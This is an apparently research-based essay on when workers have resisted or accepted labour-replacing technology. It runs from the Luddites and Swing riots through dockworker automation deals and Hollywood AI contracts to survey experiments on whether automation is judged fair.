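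A third explanation is hardship. Napoleon's wars and Britain's blockade had closed European markets, and the United States shut its ports to British ships in 1809. Harvests failed in 1810 and 1811, so food became more expensive as wages fell. Binfield argues that machines were the easiest threat for textile workers to attack, but not the main one. He points out that Luddism ended when the government lifted its trade restrictions and food prices eased.

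The timing fits the hardship explanation well, but the same months also brought troops, spies and some wage concessions, any of which could have calmed the unrest. Hardship also does not explain why attackers in a hosier's house would break one frame and leave the one beside it. The explanation would be weaker still if machine-breaking had been just as common in good years. Horn believes that British industrial protest in general tended to come when trade was improving, although 1811 was a clear exception.

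The three explanations can all be partly true. Hunger may explain when people rioted, the difficulty of striking may explain why they broke machines, and custom may explain which frames they broke. The Nottinghamshire evidence is the most useful on fairness, because knitters there accepted or attacked the same machine depending on the terms on which its owner used it. Those terms mostly concerned distribution, meaning who got the work and how much they earned. The knitters did ask hosiers to meet them, but they wanted the meetings to settle prices, which fits Thibaut and Walker's control theory.

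### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The data on the Swing riots are much better. Threshing, or separating grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times, so labourers lost much of that income. Riots began in Kent in August 1830, and over 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials as well as machine-breaking.

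Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and compared these data with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

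That difference alone does not establish a cause. Parishes with machines might have had more riots for other reasons, and farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect. The records were also poor, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes but only 36 of these had appeared in the advertisements.

Caprettini and Voth dealt with this by using what statisticians call an instrument, something that affects how many machines a place has but affects riots only through the machines. Theirs was the share of heavy clay soil in each parish. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was hard to grow on heavy British clay. Parishes on clay therefore had fewer machines, and nobody had chosen their soil with riots in mind. The calculation compares two effects of soil:

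effect of a machine on riots = (effect of soil on riots) ÷ (effect of soil on machines)

Going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil was associated with 0.218 fewer riots and 0.034 fewer recorded machines per parish. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 6.4 extra riots for each additional machine.

This figure is high compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish, probably because the records missed many machines. In the parishes where rioters attacked machines, the records listed only about one in nine. If that was true everywhere, each recorded machine stands for several real ones, and the effect of one real machine would be nearer 0.7 riots, which is still large.

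The method works only if soil had no other influence on unrest. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to spending on poor relief, to the share of people working in agriculture, or to riots before 1830, when threshing machines were less common. These are good checks, but wheat farms might still have differed from other farms in ways that mattered only in a year as bad as 1830.

The machines were far from the sole cause of the riots. Only about one parish in twenty had a recorded machine, and roughly nine out of ten parishes that rioted had none on record. A poor harvest, bad weather and news of revolution in France and Belgium also contributed.

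The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half, apparently because labourers who could find work in a nearby town left instead of rioting. The link was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, turning it into private property. Within these smaller groups, soil predicted machines too weakly to serve as an instrument, so both results are only correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive.

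Fairness does not easily explain why there was less rioting near industry. A factory in the next town did not make it fairer for a farmer to take away a labourer's winter wages, but it made the loss easier to survive. Distance to a town could matter for other reasons, such as higher farm wages near cities, but the simplest interpretation is that people rioted most when they had lost an income and had no other work to go to.

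Enclosure fits both explanations of the riots, poverty and grievance. Families who had kept a cow or some sheep on the common lost a source of food and income, so the threshing machine hit them harder. They had also lost what many regarded as a right. According to Randall, Hobsbawm and George Rudé's 1969 history of the riots presents the rioters as people who were losing their rights and customary expectations to an aggressive capitalism. We can't tell from the data whether poverty or grievance better explains the riots, because nobody measured how fair labourers thought enclosure was. Comparing villages that lost the same amount of land on different terms, for instance where some labourers had received compensation, would help.

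### Repression in England, concession in France

The English authorities mostly responded with force. In 1812 the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. By Horn's count, Luddites and Swing rioters together killed two people, and the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812–13 and nineteen people in 1830, nine of them for machine-breaking. The courts also sent more than 200 Swing rioters to Australia. Parliament removed most of the laws the workers had appealed to, including the apprenticeship rules and the magistrates' power to set wages, both gone by 1814.

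Local officials were often more lenient than the government in London. In 1830 so many magistrates recommended that farmers give up their threshing machines that Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible, wrote to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property. In one part of Wiltshire, farmers put their own machines outside for the crowd to break. They may have agreed with the labourers, or they may have feared losing their barns if they refused.

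French authorities found repression harder during the revolution of 1789. Crowds around Rouen destroyed more than 700 spinning machines between July and October, and the authorities responded with cannon and the gallows. Elsewhere they gave way. In Troyes, a crowd killed the mayor in September, partly because he had favoured machines. The next day the town's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although the ban put at least 800 people out of work. In Saint-Étienne, artisans wrecked Jacques Sauvade's metal workshop, and he accused the authorities of refusing to look for the culprits in order to keep the peace. He had invested 5,000 livres, received 1,500 in compensation after two years of asking, and eventually moved his business to a town whose workers accepted the machines.

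Horn argues that fear of the crowd delayed French mechanisation by years, while English manufacturers could rely on the state and kept mechanising. Some manufacturers in Troyes wrote that riots had made them stop buying machines, but they were petitioning for public money at the time and had an incentive to blame someone else. Earlier historians thought that workers' hostility was never a serious obstacle in France, and war, smuggling and shortages of raw materials also held industry back. If Horn is right, machines spread faster in England mainly because the state made resistance dangerous, so their spread is not evidence that English workers had come to accept them.

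Force did not permanently end machine-breaking in England. Lancashire rioters attacked 21 factories and smashed 1,000 looms in 1826, more than in the Luddite years. Rioters also sometimes succeeded. After attacks in Wiltshire between 1799 and 1802, gig mills were absent from the area until after 1815. The Swing rioters soon lost the wage rises they had won, but threshing machines did not return to most of southern England in similar numbers for at least a generation. Hobsbawm thought this was the most effective machine-breaking of all, but admitted that nobody can say how much of its success was due to farmers who had never much wanted the machines.

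Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, which found that the Swing riots also helped bring about political reform. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more of the middle class, but not to the labourers who had rioted. Machine-breaking died out as a way of settling disputes at about the same time. Hobsbawm writes that over the following decades trade unions gradually stopped trying to keep machines out and instead bargained over who would run them and on what terms.

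## When have workers accepted machines that replace labour?

Bargaining over machines, which replaced machine-breaking, is unusually well documented on the docks of the American West Coast. In 1960 the longshoremen, who load and unload ships, gave up the rules that protected their jobs from machines in exchange for payment from their employers. In 1971 their union shut every port on the coast.

### The 1960 dock agreement

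The longshoremen's union, the ILWU, grew out of a long and bloody strike in 1934. IBEW Local 1245's *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves* (2017), another union's account of the deal, starts with the bargaining power this history gave them. The union used some of that power to get rules that slowed cargo handling. The Los Angeles longshoreman Dan Imbagliazzo describes two of these rules in *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!* (2001). Truck drivers had to unload cargo from their pallets onto the warehouse floor, where longshoremen put it back on pallets for the ship. Slings could carry no more than 2,100 pounds, so coils of steel went aboard one at a time.

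Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the longshoremen's union gave up double handling, most load limits, and any rule that made employers hire more men than a job needed. Employers had to discuss crew sizes with the union before they introduced a new method. If the talks failed, employers could use the crew they wanted while the dispute went to arbitration, and the longshoremen had to keep working unless their safety was really at risk. The union could still object if the work became too heavy for an individual.

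In return, the employers paid into a fund. It began with $1.5 million they had already set aside, and they added $5 million a year for five and a half years, making $29 million in all. The money paid for two main things:

- A guarantee of weekly earnings. According to Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation*, this was 35 hours a week at $3.19 an hour. It applied only when machines or new methods had cut a man's hours, not when trade was bad, and it would shrink if the fund ran short.
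- Early retirement. A man with 25 years of service could retire at 62 on $220 a month until his Social Security pension began. If he worked until 65 he received $7,920 at once, which equals 36 payments of $220 and is more than a year of guaranteed pay.

The union set the amounts of the retirement benefits, so it had more say over how to divide the money than over the machines. The employers also protected themselves against stoppages that broke the agreement, which could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the annual payment.

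Members had many chances to be heard before the deal was made. Labor Arts' *Debating Modernization and Mechanization Agreement, circa 1959* describes debates in caucuses, conferences and membership meetings all along the coast. Even so, more than a third of voters opposed the agreement, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, an article in a San Francisco history archive. The article puts the industry's savings from 1960 to 1966 at about $200 million, so the fund gave the longshoremen about a seventh of the savings, although they also got wage rises. The union's president, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues took the offer because they thought that holding off the machines would eventually lead to a showdown, with little help from other unions and none from the government.

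Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* reports that containers then cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director for most of this period, judged in 1979 that the men had accepted the new technology partly because it seemed inevitable and partly because it made the work easier. Air Freight News, which quotes Fairley, adds that nobody was laid off. Fairley had helped negotiate the deal and had reason to think well of it, but for more than a decade the men did let the machines in without sabotage or a coastwide strike.

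### Why the longshoremen struck in 1971

The members' votes show how their support for the bargain changed.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Accept the first agreement? | More than a third against |
| 1966 | Renew it? | 42% against |
| June 1971 | Strike? | 9,317 to 343 in favour |
| December 1971 | Accept the employers' last offer? | 10,072 to 746 against |
| February 1972 | Accept the settlement? | 6,803 to 2,761 in favour |

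The deal protected the fully registered longshoremen who were working in 1960. Below them were the "B men", who did much of the heaviest work in the ships' holds. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, a critical account, points out that B men had no vote on the 1966 renewal, while retired members in San Francisco did. The renewal won in San Francisco and lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle. It therefore passed partly on the votes of retired members who would never work under it, while many of the workers it would harm couldn't vote.

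Imbagliazzo writes that output rose by 139% and labour costs per ton fell by 30% over the ten years of the agreements. Between 1966 and 1970 the hours worked on the docks fell from 26.7 million to 19.7 million. Men who retired collected a bonus of about a year's wages, and the rest lost work. By 1971 the West Coast longshoremen had no guaranteed hours, while East Coast dockers, who belonged to a different union, were guaranteed 2,080 hours a year and had kept their crew sizes. The West Coast men could see in New York the kind of better result that, in Folger's theory, breeds resentment.

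The strikers wanted the work of packing and unpacking containers, not an end to their use. They also wanted guaranteed weekly pay, higher pensions and more local say over crews on new kinds of ship. The strike began on 1 July and closed all 56 ports. In October, the men went back after President Nixon's government obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, which can suspend a strike for 80 days. According to the employers' chronology, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972), the two sides had by then agreed on pensions, a rise of 72 cents an hour in the first year and weekly guarantees of 36 hours for the senior men and 18 for the B men. They still disagreed about a cap on the cost of the guarantee, container work, crew sizes and "steady men".

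Steady men were skilled machine operators whom employers hired full time. The union's hiring hall had always given jobs first to whoever had worked least, to share the work fairly. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* explains that the steady men now worked long hours for high pay while most of the others were down to three days a week. In late October, with the court order in force, steady men in Los Angeles began resigning, and the resignations increased until a court ordered the union to supply replacements. They were giving up the best-paid work on the docks. The chronology doesn't give their reasons, but they may have thought the arrangement unfair to their workmates, or their workmates may have made it unpleasant to stay.

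The strike resumed in January and ended in February 1972, after 134 days on the picket lines. The men won a pay guarantee, better pensions and most of the container work within 50 miles of the ports. A federal board that controlled wages then cut the first year's rise from 15.7% to 10%.

I would not call the 1960 agreement a failure on this evidence, since it kept labour peace for eleven years. But it compensated the dockworkers of 1960, and by 1971 many of those working on the docks were worse off because of it.

 

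### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

Workers who strike after a new machine is introduced may be striking over something else. Researchers can tell the two kinds of strike apart during Sweden's electrification, because the state recorded what each strike was about. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) compared strikes in 2,470 parishes in the early twentieth century, when farms and factories were replacing muscle and steam with electric motors.

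A plain comparison of parishes with and without electricity could mislead, because power lines may have gone first to places where industry was already growing. So Molinder and colleagues concentrated on 192 parishes that got power largely because they lay between two big state hydropower plants, which the government wanted to connect. They then calculated:

effect of electricity = (change in strikes in these parishes) − (change in strikes elsewhere)

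The connected parishes had shown no unusual trend in strikes beforehand, which makes it more likely that electricity caused the difference.

In parishes connected to electricity, strikes rose by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%. Strikes for higher wages rose by almost 10%, while strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose by only about 3%. Of the more than 5,600 strikes recorded from 1891 to 1920, just two were openly meant to block new technology. Unlike the Luddites, most of these workers had something to gain. The labour force in the connected parishes grew by about 11%, and workers moved from farms into medium-skilled jobs. Molinder and colleagues conclude that electricity strengthened the workers' bargaining position and that they used it to ask for a larger share.

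The people who lost work were mostly farm labourers, because electric motors could do their threshing. Their strikes did not increase significantly. This is weak evidence of acceptance, because farm labourers were hard to organise and had no lasting national union until 1918. The records also list only the official cause of each strike, and workers who resented a machine might have found it easier to ask for higher wages. In industry and services alone, the rise in wage strikes was not statistically distinguishable from the rise in defensive strikes.

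### Hollywood, the East Coast ports and German works councils

Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* (2023) lists what they won. Writers gained some say over AI, since a studio cannot require them to use AI software and must disclose any AI-generated material it hands over. The studios also agreed to meet the guild to discuss how they use AI. AI output does not count as source material, so a studio cannot give a writer an AI-generated script and pay only the fee for a rewrite, as the guild's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The deal protects writers' pay and credit but does not give them a share of whatever the studios save by using AI.

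The 2025 East Coast ports contract, which covers automated cranes and other port machinery, goes further on both. Dockers in the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024 and went back after employers agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). The two sides did not settle the terms on automation until January. The ILA distrusted the employers' offer to staff semi-automated cranes. In its *Message to ILA Members Regarding the Breakdown of Negotiations with USMX*, the union's leaders predicted that employers would bring in semi-automation first and full automation later.

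The contract, published by the employers' association USMX, bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 2030. For other new technology, an employer must give written notice and then negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. Except for minor changes, employers cannot introduce the technology until this process ends. On the West Coast in 1960, employers could introduce the technology first and argue about it later. This difference matters because the side that benefits from delay has little reason to settle quickly.

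The dockers' share comes as container royalties, a payment per ton introduced in 1960 to make up for the work lost to containers. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers had been keeping half the royalties above a tonnage limit and will now pay out the full amount, which could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at busy ports. Employers must also add one job for every semi-automated crane, although in New Jersey the new jobs are in maintenance. The contract still allows some automation. An executive at the terminal operator Ports America told Lloyd's List that the company would start operating yard cranes remotely in some terminals "almost immediately", having held back under the old contract.

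Three Hollywood contracts from 2026 add only a little. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild, which can ask to discuss payment but is not guaranteed any. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* describes similar talks for directors, along with employer-funded training in AI. The actors accepted a rule that producers may use AI performers only where they bring "significant additional value" over a live actor or the actor's digital double.

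In Germany, employees elect works councils to represent them inside a firm. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff, which covers many AI systems, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. Since 2021 the Act has made it easier for a council to bring in an outside expert on AI. A council cannot veto job cuts, but in a large restructuring it can usually insist on a "social plan" that compensates the people who lose their jobs.

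### What the ratification votes can show

Union members approved all of these American contracts by large margins. The writers voted 99% in favour of their 2023 contract, according to Louisville Public Media's *Writers union votes to ratify contract ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023). The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) reported nearly 99% in favour of the ports contract. The writers' 2026 contract passed by 4,282 votes to 456.

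These figures are poor evidence of what people think about the AI terms, because members vote on the whole package and the alternative may be a strike. The ports package included a 62% pay rise, and the 2026 writers' deal was mainly about rescuing a health fund, with at least $321 million in extra contributions. The actors' contract won 91.4% of the votes, but *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* gives turnout as 19.3%, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it.

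Dockers who spoke anonymously to Labor Notes before the ports vote complained that their leaders had negotiated in secret and had not asked members for their views. They still expected the contract to pass, and it did, almost unanimously. A handful of interviews proves little, but the Swedish experiments also suggest that people will accept a result this good even when they dislike how it was reached.

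### Bargaining power

Perhaps fairness has little to do with this, and workers consent when they are strong enough to make employers compensate them. British newspaper printing shows what can happen when they are too weak to do so. In January 1986, after talks with the unions failed, Rupert Murdoch's News International moved its four national newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in east London. Journalists there could type their articles straight into a computer, which eliminated much of the printers' traditional work. About 6,000 workers went on strike and the company dismissed them. Members of an electricians' union helped run the plant, the papers kept appearing, and the strike ended in defeat in February 1987. Other national newspapers soon adopted similar technology.

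The printers had bargaining power because a newspaper cannot be sold a day late, and they lost that power once the company could print without them. Mechanisation succeeded although the workers had neither accepted it nor agreed to its terms. Anyone who claims that technological change requires fairness has to explain this case, and the obvious explanation is that the employer no longer needed the workers' consent.

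Power also explains who got what in the other cases. The senior longshoremen had the votes and the guarantee, and the B men had neither. Swedish factory workers struck for higher wages, while the farm labourers whom motors replaced mostly did not strike. Government decisions also shifted the balance. Nixon obtained a court order that sent the West Coast men back to work for 80 days. In 2024 President Biden declined to seek one, and the East Coast dockers had their pay rise within three days, though a shipping boom had also left employers with plenty of cash.

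Power is a weaker explanation for what workers chose to fight for. In December 1971 the longshoremen rejected an offer by more than 13 to 1, although wages and pensions were largely settled. The remaining issues included how to divide the shrinking work among themselves, and some of the steady men walked away from the jobs the disputed system gave them. Both actions look like judgements about distributive fairness. But most of the strikers stood to gain work from the changes they demanded, so self-interest would have led them the same way, and nobody surveyed them about what they thought was fair.

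The evidence that procedure led workers to accept machines is weaker. The 1960 agreement followed long debate and a vote, and it lasted while workers' hours held up. The East Coast contract followed secret talks, yet workers approved it almost unanimously. Having a say seems to have mattered mostly when workers could use it to change the terms, which is consistent with Thibaut and Walker's control theory.

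Timing may therefore matter for workers facing AI. The West Coast longshoremen negotiated while ships still could not sail without them, and they got a guarantee and a pension, among other things, in exchange for their work rules. The printers at Wapping were bargaining with a company that had already built the plant that would replace them. An office worker whose employer is still testing an AI system is closer to the longshoremen's position, but usually has no union or strike fund to bargain with.

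## What makes people call a company's decision to automate fair?

Public opinion may restrain an employer that wants to replace workers with AI, even if those workers have no union, because customers can shop elsewhere and voters can ask for a tax on automation. In survey experiments, people judge a company largely by how well it was doing before it automated and by who gains afterwards. It is much less clear whether they also care how the company made its decision, because the main experiments on automation never varied the process.

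### Entitlement to existing terms

For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone about imaginary firms that changed wages, prices or rents. When a story had two versions, each person heard only one, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other.

| What the firm does | Share who called it unfair |
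|---|---|
| Cuts pay by 5% while making money, because cheaper workers are available | 77% |
| Makes the same cut while losing money | 32% |
| Cuts an employee's pay from $9 an hour to the new local rate of $7 | 83% |
| Pays $7 to a new person after that employee leaves | 27% |
| Cuts pay by 10% when business stops growing | 61% |
| Drops a regular 10% bonus when business stops growing | 20% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a principle they call dual entitlement, under which workers have a claim to their existing terms and the firm has a claim to its usual profit. The firm may not worsen the workers' terms to increase its profit, but it may do so to protect its profit. The affected person's need matters little in these judgments. For example, three-quarters of people accepted a landlord passing on higher costs to a tenant on a fixed income who would then have to move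 out.

None of these stories involved a machine, but the principle suggests how people would judge automation. If a thriving translation agency replaces a translator with AI to earn more, most people should call that unfair. If rivals using AI are about to put the agency out of business, most should accept it. They should probably also accept it if the agency waits for her to retire and doesn't hire anyone else, because the entitlement belongs to her and not to the job. Research by Thomas Kurer and Aina Gallego found that routine work has shrunk mainly because firms hired fewer replacements for people who left, and less because of layoffs. This may be one reason earlier automation caused less anger than its effect on employment would suggest.

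The first prediction is the least certain. A pay cut only moves money from the worker to the owner, whereas a machine also makes production cheaper, which leaves more to share. Kahneman and colleagues asked who should get the savings when costs fall. In one story, a factory's cost of making a table fell by $20 and it kept its price the same, which 47% called unfair. In another, the cost fell by $40 and the factory cut its price by $20. The factory gained $20 a table both times, but only 21% called the second decision unfair. Most people didn't object when the factory kept all the savings, but fewer objected when customers got a share.

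Many people also said they would punish an unfair firm. For example, 69% said they would go to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one discriminated against its older workers. But five minutes is a small sacrifice, and respondents only had to state their intention by telephone.

Entitlements can also fade. Kahneman and colleagues stress that people use existing terms as a reference point because those terms are normal, not because they are just, and that terms that seem unfair at first can become the new reference point. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) studied how people's experience of a market shapes their sense of a fair price. If replacing staff with AI becomes routine, people may stop calling it unfair even though employers treat workers no better than before.

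### Cheaper cars, phones and vaccines

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) tested what makes automation itself seem fair in an experiment with 8,033 working-age adults. The participants lived in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and were surveyed in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing a computer-based technology to raise productivity, but the researchers randomly varied the rest of the information.

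- One-sixth read only about the costs to workers. An employee of 20 years called the change devastating, and said that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower pay.
- One-sixth read vaguely about the trade-offs. The product's price could fall, and some jobs would appear while others disappeared.
- Two-thirds saw four tables, each with specific figures for prices, jobs and wages before and after the change.

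People then rated how much they agreed that the company's decision was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.23 after the costs-only story, 3.68 after the vague description and 3.37 after the specific figures.

The researchers had not expected vague information to produce the highest ratings. They suggest that people who saw no figures imagined a better deal than the one in the average table, where prices fell by about a fifth, 100 of the 200 low-skilled workers lost their jobs, and the firm hired 67 more high-skilled workers. Even with the most favourable prices and job numbers, the average rating was only 3.60. Sympathy may also explain part of the gap between the first two groups, because the costs-only story included a distressed employee and the vague description mentioned no one.

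The tables formed a conjoint experiment. These are each feature's effect on the five-point scale, with wages as American and Canadian participants saw them.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20% lower instead of unchanged | +0.24 |
| Price | 50% lower instead of unchanged | +0.33 |
| High-skilled jobs | 150 gained instead of none | +0.10 |
| Low-skilled jobs | 150 lost instead of 50 | −0.08 |
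| Low-skilled pay | Cut from $30,000 to $25,000 instead of $20,000 | +0.08 |
| High-skilled pay | Raised from $100,000 to $150,000 instead of $125,000 | −0.01 (could be chance) |

Halving the price raised the average rating from 3.19 to 3.52, about four times the effect of another 100 people losing their jobs. Most of that increase came from the first 20% off the price, and the next 30 points added only 0.09. But few firms would halve their prices because of one new technology, and every table people rated included at least 50 lost jobs and a pay cut for the low-skilled workers who stayed.

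Among Americans, only price had a clear effect, and changes in jobs or wages made no detectable difference. The results also depended on how carefully people read the tables. Those who correctly answered two questions about their first table rated automation 0.44 higher when the price halved, while those who got both wrong did not react to the price. The information had much the same effect on people whose own jobs were at risk from automation as on everyone else.

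These results make it hard to treat fairness and aggregate gains as opposing considerations, as both sides of the argument tend to do, because people called the decision fairer when more was gained. But a lower price benefits everyone who buys the product, and people may have liked it because the gain was widely shared. The experiment can't separate the effect of the gain's size from the effect of sharing it. Neither can the 1980s question about tables, because the total saving was larger in the version where customers got some of it. A better test would hold the saving constant and vary whether it went to shareholders, customers or the workers who lost their jobs.

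People may also have used "fair" to express general approval. Magistro and colleagues asked people whether they would make the same decision if they ran the company, and the features that made a decision seem fairer also made people more willing to make it. The one exception was that people who saw specific figures called the decision fairer than people who read only about the costs, but they were no more willing to make it themselves.

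No version of the experiment mentioned whether the firm had consulted its workers, warned them or offered them severance pay, so the results neither support nor undermine the claim that a fair process makes people more likely to accept automation.

Magistro and colleagues also asked about eight government policies. Retraining was the most popular in every group, at about 4.0 out of 5, and limits on skilled immigration were the least popular, at about 3.0. None of the information changed the averages by more than 0.07, which could be due to chance. The policy closest to opposing automation was a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Average support for it was 3.51 among people who had read only about the costs and 0.035 lower among those who had read the vague description, although the two groups' fairness ratings differed by 0.45. This is evidence against the broad claim that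 fairness judgements drive acceptance, at least where acceptance means what people want the government to do. But a judgement about one imaginary factory may be too minor to change someone's view of taxes.

### Does automation change what people want from government?

Other research has also found that reading about automation barely changes people's policy preferences. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) gave 2,977 Americans an article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. Some versions gave no reason for the layoffs, and others blamed machines. Mentioning machines made no difference to support for retraining, financial help, regulation, taxes on firms, tariffs or immigration limits.

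It didn't make the workers' loss seem more unfair either. If anything, it made participants more supportive of firms that automate. They chose between saying that firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost, and saying that there should be limits on how many jobs robots can take. The share choosing the first answer rose by 4.2 percentage points, from 35.7%, but about six in ten still wanted limits. The rise is only just statistically significant, and Ladreit tested many outcomes, so it is weak evidence on its own. It does fit Di Tella and Rodrik's finding that people were more willing to restrict imports after offshoring than after automation.

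Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, who found that raising awareness of automation neither increased support for policies to prepare workers for it nor reduced opposition to globalisation. People still opposed trade and immigration after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang and Anil Menon later showed people forecasts of transformative AI arriving on dates that ranged from 2026 to 2060. Early dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported retraining and similar measures, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

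These null results have several possible explanations. One is that support for helping workers is already high. About three-quarters of Ladreit's control group favoured retraining and financial assistance without any mention of robots, which leaves limited room for an increase. Another is that people think automation will affect others rather than themselves. The article made Ladreit's participants more pessimistic about American jobs in general but not about their own.

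An average effect can also hide opposite effects on different people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Germans and Americans scientific information about how automation is likely to affect work. The information reduced their concerns, but its effect on which policies they wanted depended on what they had believed beforehand, and could even be opposite for people with different beliefs.

If people ignore automation because they feel safe, telling them their own risk should have more effect. Golin and Rauh told workers the probability of losing a job in their occupation, and this changed the levels of taxation and handouts they preferred. Workers also said they were more likely to join a union, but not more likely to retrain or change occupation. Most of the effect came from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, which looks more like self-interest than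 a judgement about fairness. The result is uncertain, however, because Zhang also gave people job-specific information and found no change in policy preferences.

The best evidence that unfairness itself matters comes from Jeffrey's (2021) *Automation and the future of work*, an experiment with 2,500 British residents. As people felt more vulnerable to automation, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. It rose only when Jeffrey added political rhetoric that led them to see the resulting inequality as unfair. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*, the rhetoric was that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense. The rhetoric had a larger effect on more educated people.

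So an appeal to grievance changed opinion where an appeal to fear had not. The grievance was about distribution, since the message concerned who gains and who pays, not how anyone made the decision. The rhetoric may also have worked because it gave people someone to blame, which neither Ladreit's article nor the tables in the four-country experiment did, or because it gave them new information about where the money goes. Either way, the result suggests that opinion could change faster once politicians start to campaign on the issue.

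People may also want to protect others without feeling threatened themselves. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use it for three work tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. Those who used it felt no more likely to lose their jobs. They became more positive about AI and less keen on government limits on its use. But they became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further left.

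Haslberger and colleagues think the users expected to benefit personally but worried about people who would lose out through no fault of their own. If this plausible explanation is right, a person can welcome AI and still object to how it affects others. However, the researchers did not set out the explanation in advance, and they ran the experiment in July 2023, when anyone with an account was an early user and perhaps unusually confident.

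People can also ask for automation to be slowed or prevented, not just for workers to be compensated. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that learning about the risks of technology raised support for slowing it down, but not for compensation. Ladreit describes a similar result from an experiment by Nicole Wu, in which reading about automation increased demand to restrict companies' use of new technology. The usual list of retraining, benefits and tariffs may therefore miss support for such restrictions, the response that matters most to a company that wants to automate.

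### Losing a job to a robot or to another person

People's feelings about automation also depend on whose job it is. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) studied almost 2,000 participants from North America and Europe. When participants imagined watching a company replace its staff, 67% preferred new human workers to robots, but only 40% preferred a human replacement when they imagined losing their own job (Reynolds, 2019, *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*). Their anger, sadness and frustration followed the same pattern.

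The explanation is that someone who loses a job to another person may conclude that their replacement is better, whereas few people measure their worth against a machine. Participants rated replacement by a robot as less threatening to their identity but more threatening to their economic future, presumably because a robot that can do the job in one firm can do it in others.

This evidence is about distress rather than fairness, and every participant was choosing between two ways for someone to lose a job. It still matters for interpreting surveys, because most people who answer questions about AI layoffs are onlookers. They may object to the machine more strongly than the workers it replaces, who may care more about how they will earn a living than about what replaced them.

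In Technical University of Munich's *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology*, Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, suggested that employee representatives might react less strongly to job losses from automation than to those from, for example, outsourcing. The American East Coast dockers are a counterexample, since their union bargained over cranes for months after it had won its pay rise. Newer AI may also hurt people's pride more than a factory robot does. A translator who is replaced by AI that learned from translators' work, and who hears that its prose reads better, can easily compare themselves with it. We can't learn how that feels from the 2019 experiments.

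### Layoffs blamed on AI

No published experiment on AI layoffs seems to have varied whether the company consults staff, how much notice and severance it gives them, or whether it is prospering or close to bankruptcy, although little-known ones may exist. Recent studies have mostly varied what people know about AI.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) describes a typical experiment, registered in June 2026 with a planned sample of 1,500. Participants watch one of three videos, about how technology can substitute for workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. Some later read that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that the wealthy own most of these. That message could test whether an unequal split of the gains changes people's views on taxing capital. The registration contains no results.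 *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, describes another experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs.

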